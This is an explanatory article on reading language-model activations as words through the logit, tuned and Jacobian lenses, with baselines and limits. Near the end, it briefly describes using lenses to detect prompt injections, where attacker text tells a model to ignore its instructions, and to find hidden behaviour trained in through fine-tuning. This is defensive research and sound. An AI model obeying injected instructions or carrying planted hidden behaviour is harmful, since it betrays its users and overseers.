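# Reading a Model's Internal Vectors as Words: Methods and Limits

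## How a model's vectors are matched to words

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to work out what a trained neural network computes between input and output. A network stores its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, called vectors, and the vector at one layer for one input is called an activation. People can't tell what an activation represents by looking at its numbers, so one family of methods compares it with a set of vectors whose meanings are already known and lists the closest matches. The set may contain vectors for every word in a language model's vocabulary, for labelled concepts such as "striped", or for patches of training photographs.

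### One prompt through a transformer

A competent language model continues the prompt "The Space Needle is in" with "Seattle". Today's language models are transformers, which first split the text into tokens, the words or word fragments in a fixed list called the vocabulary. We assume here that each of the five words is one token. For each token, the model looks up a vector, called the token's embedding, in a matrix $W_E$ with one row per vocabulary entry. Older models then add a second vector for position, while newer ones handle position later, inside the attention step. At this stage, the vector at "Needle" encodes little beyond the identity of that word.

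A stack of layers then updates all five vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something to add to it, so that, leaving out some rescaling,

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

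*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues traced where "Seattle" enters this sum. Feed-forward blocks in the early layers retrieve the fact at the positions of "Space Needle", and attention blocks in later layers carry it to the last position, where the model produces the next word.

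After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "in" by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which holds one vector per token. This takes the inner product of the activation with each token's vector, multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results. Each token gets one score, called a logit, and "Seattle" should get the highest. Every transformer ends by matching an activation to words in this way, and a lens does something similar at earlier layers.

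A token has two vectors, one for input and one for output, and they are not interchangeable. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, which reduces to $W_U W_E$. If unembedding reversed embedding, this model would predict "Barack" after "Barack". When trained to predict the next token, it instead learns which tokens tend to follow which, and predicts "Obama". They also point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The individual numbers in an activation therefore have no meaning of their own, and any meaning has to be found in directions.

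### Anchors, maps and scores

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, wrote down a form that covers two existing lenses and their own. There is a set of candidate descriptions, each with a reference vector. A function scores the activation against every reference vector, and the method returns the descriptions with the $k$ highest scores. Concept vectors and prototypes fit the same form once it has a slot for a map that first carries the activation into the space where the reference vectors live. Call a description with its reference vector an anchor. Then, for an activation $h$, a map $m$ and reference vectors $r_j$,

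$$s_j = f\big(m(h),\, r_j\big),$$

and the readout is the list of anchors with the largest $s_j$. Anyone who builds such a method has to choose the anchors, the map and the scoring rule.

| Method | Anchors and reference vectors | Map | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | Tokens, with their input embeddings | None | Cosine similarity |
| Logit lens | Tokens, with their unembedding vectors | None, apart from rescaling | Inner product |
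| Jacobian lens | Tokens, with their unembedding vectors | One matrix per layer | Inner product |
| LatentLens | Words in sentences, with the activations they produce | None | Cosine similarity |
| Concept vectors | Labelled concepts, with directions obtained from labelled examples | None | Inner product, or the output's sensitivity to a step in that direction |
| Prototype networks | Training examples or parts of them, with learned vectors | The network's own earlier layers | Distance or similarity |

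The choice of anchors limits what a readout can contain. A lens over the vocabulary can return only tokens, many of which are word fragments, so it has no entry for an idea that takes three words to express. Concept vectors can represent any concept, but only if someone has collected examples of it beforehand. *Lenses* (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024) describes the main attraction of lenses over trained classifiers as not needing predefined labels.

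Leaving out the map is risky because it means assuming that the model uses the same directions for the same things at layer 5 as at the final layer. Zhang and colleagues call this assumption the main weakness of reading intermediate activations through $W_U$, since in some models the representation rotates considerably from layer to layer.

The scoring rule can change which word an activation is matched to. Suppose a two-dimensional activation is (3, 1), and the reference vectors are (1, 0) for "Seattle" and (2, 2) for "city". The inner product is 3 for "Seattle" and 8 for "city", so "city" is the match. The inner product favors tokens with long reference vectors. Cosine similarity divides out the lengths and gives 0.95 for "Seattle" and 0.89 for "city", so the match becomes "Seattle".

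### Why a direction might stand for a concept

Matching vectors to words requires that networks store concepts in a form that a fixed vector can pick out. The assumption that they do is called the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) state it in *Toy Models of Superposition*: each feature $i$ of the input has a direction $W_i$, and an activation is the sum $\sum_i x_i W_i$, where $x_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. Part of their argument for it is that most of the computation in a layer is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick up a feature in a single step if the feature is a direction, but not if it has a more complicated form.

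The classic evidence is arithmetic on word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", but it is less solid than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, reached 75% on an early test of such analogies but fell below 30% on a larger one. The survey also describes a case where linear structure turned out to be clearer than it first appeared. Neel Nanda and colleagues used linear classifiers to read the board from the activations of a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. The classifiers reached only 62–75% when the pieces were labelled "black or white", but 99% when they were labelled "mine or yours". The information had been encoded along directions all along, but in terms of whose pieces they were, not the colors researchers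 had been looking for.

Some features do not lie along single directions. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and they arrange numbers in a spiral when adding them. Researchers therefore usually distinguish a strong hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features well. Lee and colleagues observe that the weak version cannot be refuted, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". They want every such claim to specify the model, layer, feature and data. That seems right, and it means that success with one concept in one layer is weak evidence that the same approach will work for another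 concept or layer.

A second hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably has to represent far more concepts than that. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Using them causes some interference between concepts, though not much if few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

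Neighbouring feature directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, the inner product with either neighbour is cos 72°, about 0.31, even though neither neighbour is present. Because of this interference, anyone who reads activations by inner products will find faint traces of concepts that are not there. The experiment demonstrates superposition in a toy model, and the paper reporting it says it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Both ideas remain useful hypotheses.

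### Present, used, complete

Suppose a lens returns "Seattle" at a middle layer of the Space Needle prompt. People draw at least three conclusions from such a result, and each needs its own test.

The most modest conclusion is that the information is present: someone could recover "Seattle" from the activation. The standard test is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from activations, and to check it on fresh examples. High accuracy is not enough, because a flexible probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore proposed training the same probe on a control task that only the probe can learn, with labels assigned at random. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

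$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy, which is one reason people prefer simple probes. A lens takes its reference vectors directly from the model and has no training step in which it could memorise labels. Its more likely error is to miss a concept that is in the activation. Krojer and colleagues found that the logit lens missed much of what their own anchors picked up.

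A stronger conclusion is that the model uses the information. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature repeatedly confuses this with the information being present, though a network can carry information that no later computation uses. Researchers test for use by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes to match. Meng and colleagues did this with the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They added noise to the subject's embeddings until the probability of "Seattle" dropped sharply, then restored the original activation at one layer and position at a time and measured how much of the probability returned. Other researchers delete a direction (ablation) or add one (steering).

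Interventions can also mislead, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates with a small machine. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the same input bit, and the output is "A or B". Deleting either node alone doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the signal. An experimenter who deleted them one at a time would conclude that the machine uses neither. Real networks contain plenty of such redundancy, so an ablation that changes nothing is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the ablated part, though one that changes the output is good evidence that it does.

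The boldest conclusion is that the readout is complete, that it covers everything in the activation that matters. People seldom state this one outright, but anyone who reads a list of ten words and decides that nothing worrying is going on has assumed it. A ranked list does not reveal how much of the activation its entries account for. Here one needs a measure of coverage, and a common one is explained variance. Rebuild each activation $x$ from the matched vectors, call the result $\hat{x}$, and compute

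$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

Coverage alone can also mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, so that they could compare the learned directions with the true features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them frequent ones, and the best found 43%. Token vectors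 add another difficulty because a vocabulary has more entries than the residual stream has dimensions. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out, this means there are many ways to split the same activation into token directions.

### Noise has a top word too

A lens ranks words by score, so some word always comes first, and it cannot indicate that none of them fits the vector. If it converts the scores to probabilities, these add up to one for any vector.

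The best-matching word can look convincing even when the activation is pure noise. Suppose 50,000 anchors point in random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Their cosine similarities with a noise activation have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. The largest will be near 0.066, more than four standard deviations above the mean. That would usually count as a striking result, but here it comes from picking the largest of 50,000 values. Real token vectors are not random and cluster in places, so a researcher has to measure this baseline by putting random vectors of the right size through the same lens.

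An untrained model with the same architecture is a stronger baseline than random vectors, because it contains no learned computation to find. *The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity using the standard analysis. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, an older language model. Linear probes on every layer predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

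The trained model may still contain information about sentiment, since much of it is already in the words of the review and survives random layers. But a probe that can decode sentiment at some point in the model doesn't show that the model has computed sentiment there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar test on the locations of places, in which trained layers did better than random ones. Probes on the bare token embeddings of a small model, Pythia-160m, explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Adding random layers lowered this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the gap was far too large to be due to chance.

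A sensible-looking label does not show that a direction reflects something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. They then had a language model describe what each direction responded to, and scored the descriptions. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were about the same. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced the token embeddings with fresh noise at every occurrence. The scores also did not reflect a real difference between trained and random models. Directions from random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

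Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and held parts of the autoencoder's dictionary at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. The editing result is more troubling because interventions are supposed to be the stricter test, and it shows that they need a control too.

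Such controls are cheap. Run the method on $B$ randomised versions, count how many score at least as well as the real one, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised versions that match or beat the real score}}{B + 1}.$$

Twenty randomised versions are enough for the smallest possible $p$ to fall below the usual 0.05. The randomisation doesn't have to involve new weights. Shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activations often takes a single pass through the model or less, though each method rules out a different mistake.

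## The logit lens and the tuned lens: reading a next word from every layer

The residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so a researcher can multiply it by the unembedding matrix before the last layer too. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist did this at every layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and described the results in a post called *interpreting GPT*. The formula for this method, the logit lens, is

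$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \text{norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and norm is the rescaling that the model itself applies just before unembedding. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. At the last layer, the formula returns the model's real prediction.

At earlier layers it returns the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show this by writing $F$ for the update that each layer adds to the stream. The model's real scores are then

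$$W_U \cdot \text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{\text{later layers}} F\Big),$$

and the logit lens sets the sum to zero.

### What GPT-2's layers returned

nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, on the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3, and printed the top token at each layer and position. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. After that came words of roughly the right kind, and then the final prediction, often long before the last layer. For the text "GPT-3, an", intermediate layers returned "enormous" and "massive". When the text broke off at "aut", they returned "oreceptor" before settling on "oregressive", the correct ending.

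A model could rotate its stream between layers and still do the same computation, but the logit lens would then produce gibberish. *interpreting GPT* suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the stream, so directions stay the same unless a layer changes them, and the usual training penalty on large weights favors many small changes over one big one.

The post's author was more puzzled by what happened to the input, having expected the readout to change gradually from the current word in early layers to the next word in late ones. Instead, after a single layer the readout was already closer to the final prediction than to the input. This is odd because a model often has to copy an earlier word. Given a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked first in the readout only in the very last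 layers.

Two readers suggested comparing each layer with the input instead of the output, which cleared up part of the puzzle. The jump after the first layer was much smaller by this measure. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is too low to show up at the top of the list but fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257. The first "plasma" in the passage stayed especially high, and GPT-2 may have been keeping the word available to copy later.

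Researchers soon applied the same multiplication to a model's weights. Each unit in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector to the stream when it is active, and multiplying that vector by $W_U$ gives the tokens the unit promotes. Mor Geva and colleagues developed this reading of feed-forward blocks in 2021 and 2022, and Dar and colleagues (2022) also projected weight matrices onto the vocabulary. Many units promote related words, such as "press", "news" and "media", an example from Zhang and colleagues. But such lists should be compared with a baseline. Belrose and colleagues compared directions from a small model's attention weights with directions from shuffled weights, and found that most of the real directions were no more coherent than the shuffled ones, though a minority were much more coherent.

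### When later layers turn the vector

Suppose a model has a two-dimensional stream and only three tokens, with unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, 0) for "tree". We ignore normalisation. At some middle layer the activation is (0.2, 1.0), and the later layers turn every vector $(x, y)$ into $(y, -x)$, so this one becomes (1.0, −0.2).

| Token | Score at the middle layer | Probability | Score at the end | Probability |
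|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.2 | 0.26 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| dog | 1.0 | 0.57 | −0.2 | 0.21 |
| tree | −0.2 | 0.17 | −1.0 | 0.09 |

The logit lens might read "dog" at a middle layer when the model goes on to output "cat". If the two differ only because the model stores the same information along different directions at different layers, "dog" is a misreading. Belrose and colleagues call this change of directions representational drift.

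The researchers looked for drift in Pythia 12B by comparing the layers' covariance matrices, which record how an activation's entries vary together. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices, and the final layer's matrix often differed sharply from those before it. They first had to exclude two dimensions, introduced at layer 4, whose variance was so large that it hid this pattern.

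GPT-2 was a favorable case for the logit lens, which worked poorly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT, three families of openly available models from 2021 and 2022. nostalgebraist found the problem with GPT-Neo in 2021 and tried keeping the model's last layer in the readout, which helped only partly. Even with that change, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the top token was often the *input* token in more than half the layers. GPT-2 had shown almost the opposite, so the input token's disappearance, which puzzled nostalgebraist, does not happen in all transformers.

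The logit lens also favored some tokens whatever the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text, did the same for the model's final output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ is the model's average probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the lens's. An unbiased lens would score zero. For GPT-Neo-2.7B the result was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means that the lens's average probability for a typical output token was 16 to 32 times too low. By comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models in the paper differ by only 0.0068 bits. It is tempting to describe a column of readouts as a model updating its beliefs, but a rational reasoner's beliefs should not keep moving in a direction that an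 observer could predict in advance. The logit lens's readouts do exactly that.

### Training a map for each layer

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens in two steps. Later layers usually add something other than zero on average, so they first replaced the logit lens's zero with a constant vector $b_\ell$, learned separately for each layer. To correct for drift, they then added a learned matrix $A_\ell$, which carries activations from layer $\ell$'s directions to the final layer's:

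$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

An affine map is a matrix multiplication followed by a constant shift. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, leaving the language model unchanged, to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's readout. The map starts as the identity, so an untrained tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of maps for one model took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. Training uses no human labels, so learning facts that the model's own output doesn't reflect would not reduce the divergence.

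The tests covered GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT, Pythia and BLOOM, all old and small by 2026 standards. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens in every case and had much less bias. Tuned-lens maps trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as maps trained on Vicuna itself, so fine-tuning apparently changed the directions very little.

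*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives a sense of the size of the improvement by reporting how often the top token was the actual next word, for a 12-layer model reading 204,800 tokens.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

A lens could predict well while relying on different information from the model. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose removal changed the tuned lens's output most. They then removed each direction from the model's own activations, by setting the component along it to its average value, and ran the remaining layers to see how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that mattered more to the lens generally mattered more to the model too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean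 an identical order). No direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model.

The researchers also tested whether the lens's readout and the model's output change in the same way. At each layer of Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions, swapped in the values from an unrelated text, and compared the shift in the readout with the shift in the output. The two shifts agreed better at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Together these tests are good evidence that the tuned lens draws on information the model later uses, but they don't establish whether the word it returns names something the layer has already computed.

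### Reading the layer or predicting the output

The model with three tokens shows why that question is hard. Its tuned lens would learn the turn from $(x, y)$ to $(y, -x)$ and read "cat" at 0.70 from the middle layer, matching the output. If the turn is only a change of coordinates, the middle layer already encoded "cat", and the tuned lens has corrected the logit lens's mistake.

But the turn could also be a step of reasoning. For example, the prompt might ask which animal the neighbor's dog likes to chase. The middle layer might represent "dog", which later layers use to compute "cat". The logit lens would then read the middle layer correctly, and the tuned lens would replace an intermediate concept with the final answer. Training cannot distinguish the two cases, because its objective depends only on the activation and the final output, which are the same in both.

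This happens in real models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a question whose answer is "red" and which requires working out "Mars" first. The tuned lens returned "red" long before the model had finished. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) avoids the tuned lens for the same reason. It studies chess puzzles on which a network's intermediate layers disagree with its final move, and the tuned lens's training penalises that disagreement. The study instead sets the later layers' contributions to zero, as the logit lens does.

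The tuned lens is still useful despite this objection, because one affine map per layer can't predict everything later layers will do. Using the logit lens, Danny Halawi and colleagues had found that when a prompt contains wrong worked examples, early layers often give better answers than the final one. Belrose and colleagues repeated this with the tuned lens on BLOOM and GPT-Neo models, where the logit lens fails. On a task about how pairs of sentences relate, accuracy peaked at 40–45% partway through the layers and fell to chance by the end. The tuned lens recovered answers that later layers changed, even though it was trained to match the final output. A readout that differs from the final output is therefore fairly informative, but an early readout that matches it is weak evidence that the model has already reached its answer.

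### Common words at the top of the list

Early readouts contain a great many words like "the" and "of", and some of them come from the lens. In GPT-2, the normalisation step before unembedding multiplies each entry by a learned weight and then adds a learned constant vector $\beta$. Writing $\tilde{h}$ for the activation just before that addition, the logit lens's scores are

$$W_U(\tilde{h} + \beta) = W_U\tilde{h} + W_U\beta.$$

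The second term is the same for every input, so it can't reflect anything about the activation.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* that this constant mostly encodes how common each word is. In the smallest GPT-2, a token's entry in $W_U\beta$ had a rank correlation of 0.78 with its frequency in the training text. Removing $\beta$ raised the KL divergence between the model's average predictions and the word frequencies from 0.14 to 0.83. In BERT, activations just before $\beta$ was added were almost perpendicular to it, so the frequency information was absent until the last step added it. A lens that applies this step at layer 3 therefore adds frequency information to its reading of that layer.

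The effect is smaller in larger models. In the two largest GPT-2 models, removing $\beta$ raised the divergence only from 0.14 to 0.17. Many newer models use a normalisation that has no $\beta$. In models that have it, a researcher can subtract $\beta$ before ranking the tokens.

The tuned lens has its own constant, $b_\ell$, which complicates a prominent recent result. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Nearly 80% of these early tokens had changed by the last layer. The paper concludes that models first guess common words, because they have little context, and refine the guesses later.

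The frequent words could instead come from the constant $b_\ell$. If an activation contained no information about the next word, the best the lens could do in training would be to return the model's average prediction every time, and common words dominate that average. Gupta and colleagues tested for a frequency bias by retraining the lens with the most common token's influence on training reduced a thousandfold, and that token still dominated the early layers. This counts against one source of bias, but deleting $b_\ell$ is a more direct test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this test on Claude, Anthropic's model. Without the constant, the tuned lens's early readouts became almost identical to the logit lens's, so its advantage at those layers came from a term that doesn't depend on the input. The result may not hold for Pythia, but I would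 want to see the same test there before attributing the early guesses to the model.

Gupta and colleagues have stronger evidence for the middle layers from an experiment that doesn't use the lens. They recorded the activation at the answer position while Pythia-6.9B classified the sentiment of a review, then inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. After swaps in early layers, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D, but after swaps past a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative". In the tuned lens's readings, the available options fill the top ranks at about the same depth.

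One word can also outscore another for reasons other than frequency. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports a test in which a language model received patches of photographs. On patches showing cats, in images with no dog, the logit lens scored "dog" above "cat" until about layer 45. The test used only six cat images, but before trusting any word, it is worth checking in the same way how highly it scores on inputs where the concept is absent.

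### Words that later layers erase

Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can also unembed each component's contribution separately. This technique, direct logit attribution, is supposed to show how much each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) raised or lowered a token's final score. It assumes that whatever a head adds to the stream stays there until the end.

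Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head for which this is false. In a four-layer model, they measured how much of a head's output $b$ remained in a later activation $a$ using the ratio $a \cdot b / \lVert b \rVert^2$, which is 1 if all of it remains. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of the eight heads in that block were writing the opposite vector, removing about 91% of the original. When the researchers hid the first head's output from those six, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the later heads were reading the vector and cancelling it.

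Suppose a head adds 2 to the score for "bottom" and later heads subtract 1.8 in response. The head's net effect is 0.2, but by direct attribution it is 2. Janiak and colleagues built four prompts around this problem. One was about something in a cupboard, either on the top or on the bottom, and attribution scores showed the first-layer head favoring "bottom" over "top". They then replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times. Its apparent contribution hardly changed, so the head could not have been using the prompt to choose the word. Four other heads with high attributions lost most of theirs in the same test.

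This was one head in one small model, and the paper makes no claim about how common such erasure is. The same risk applies to a lens on the whole stream. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. The figures in *Darkness Visible* suggest that this is not rare. Under the tuned lens, the correct next word ranked first at some layer for about 47% of tokens, but at the last layer for only 39%. So for at least 8% of tokens, the correct word ranked first and was later displaced, though some of those early hits were probably luck.

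Attribution can also underestimate a head's contribution. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes heads whose output points toward the answer only after a later feed-forward block has transformed it. Such a head scores low with the raw unembedding matrix and also with the tuned lens, because an affine map can't reproduce the block's nonlinear step.

### How researchers use the two lenses now

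In 2023 Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens for detecting prompt injections, in which text from an attacker tells a model to ignore its instructions. They recorded how the probabilities of the possible answers changed from layer to layer and looked for unusual patterns. On five of nine tasks, this method separated attacked prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. But a simpler detector, which used the raw activations at one middle layer without translating them into words, did about as well or better on nearly every task.

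By 2025 and 2026, researchers routinely used the logit lens as a first check. It needs no training and works on any vector with the right number of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues describe researchers using it on single attention heads, where it helped identify heads that copy a name into the answer and others that suppress the name. Researchers also use it to label the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) considers using it to compare models before and after fine-tuning and look for hidden behavior that someone has trained in.

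Many current studies use the lens to answer a narrower question than nostalgebraist did. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) examines models that judge whether news is fake by answering A or B. In the middle layers, the top token is often an ordinary word rather than a letter, so the study also compares the probabilities of A and B alone and relies mainly on the upper layers.

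*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses the logit lens to find when a model settles on an answer while still writing out its reasoning. It checks the results with Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a second prompt and has the model describe it in words. Across 8,864 reasoning steps, the two methods agreed about 76% of the time at middle layers. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the correct answer and the logit lens did not. For this purpose, the logit lens seems fairly trustworthy when it finds an answer, but its failure to find one is much weaker evidence.

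The tuned lens now serves mostly as a correction or a robustness check. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a learned map raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 5–8% to 30–36% and made one computation visible six layers earlier. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) repeated a logit-lens analysis with tuned lenses and found no sign that the choice mattered much to its results. Opinions of the tuned lens differ partly because people use it for different purposes. It is the better tool for estimating a model's final output. For finding the steps in between, the researchers at Anthropic who compared the lenses still call the logit lens "very useful", but say they have learned nothing from the tuned lens that they did not learn from the others.

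*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats readouts from both lenses as evidence that information is present, not that the model uses it. Neither lens measures what the later layers would do if the part of the activation carrying that information changed.

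## The Jacobian lens: reading words a model is inclined to say later

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like the tuned lens, it multiplies an activation by a matrix specific to its layer and then applies the model's unembedding. The tuned lens's matrix is trained to match the model's final prediction, while the J-lens's matrix is calculated from how later layers respond to very small changes in the activation.

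### From a small change to a matrix

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. For a function with several inputs and several outputs, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in output $i$ per unit of change in input $j$, when the change is tiny. The function $f(a, b) = (ab,\ b)$, for example, has the Jacobian

$$\begin{pmatrix} b & a \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the point (3, 2), raising $b$ by 0.01 raises the first output by 0.03, but at (−3, 2) the same step lowers it by 0.03. So a Jacobian describes a function near one point, and the Jacobian at another point can be quite different.

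In a transformer, the input is the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the output is the final-layer activation $h_{\text{final},t'}$ at the same position or a later one. Because of attention, a change at "Needle" can affect what the model predicts several words on. To get one matrix per layer, the lens takes the mean of these Jacobians over many texts and over every pair of an earlier and a later (or identical) position:

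$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t,\; t' \geq t}{\text{average}}\;\; \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

Gurnee and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts resembling the text that models learn from in pretraining. The readout replaces all the layers after $\ell$ with this one matrix:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

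If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The two therefore agree at the last layer, where no computation remains.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports that the reference code sums over later positions instead of averaging, a choice that is not apparent from the formula but matters when reimplementing it. It also reports that the code skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because their activations are atypical. Normalisation removes the overall size of the sum, but summing still gives more weight to positions that have more text after them.

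Fitting the lens to a model with $d$ dimensions takes one forward pass and $d$ backward passes per prompt. Backward passes compute gradients, as in training. The lens is fitted once per model, and each later readout needs only one extra matrix multiplication. The original lens used 1,000 prompts, but *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), a public review that Anthropic requested, reports that ten work almost as well and that even one gives respectable results. Nanda's team fitted a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on four prompts, which took about an hour on eight GPUs.

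### Averaging over contexts and looking ahead

In a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes the general effect of a direction with whatever the model is using it for at that moment. Averaging keeps what the prompts have in common. In the small example above, the average of the Jacobians at (3, 2) and (−3, 2) is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The effect of $b$ on the first output depended on the context, and it has cancelled out.

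Later positions matter because models often compute information well before they output it. Nanda uses the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model hasn't yet processed the word "sport", so it retrieves many facts at once, including "basketball" and "Chicago". "Basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Jordan" but plausible a little later, so a lens that considers only the next word wouldn't necessarily rank it highly. In the original tests, versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position were only slightly better than the logit lens, and Nanda attributes most of the full lens's advantage to the later positions.

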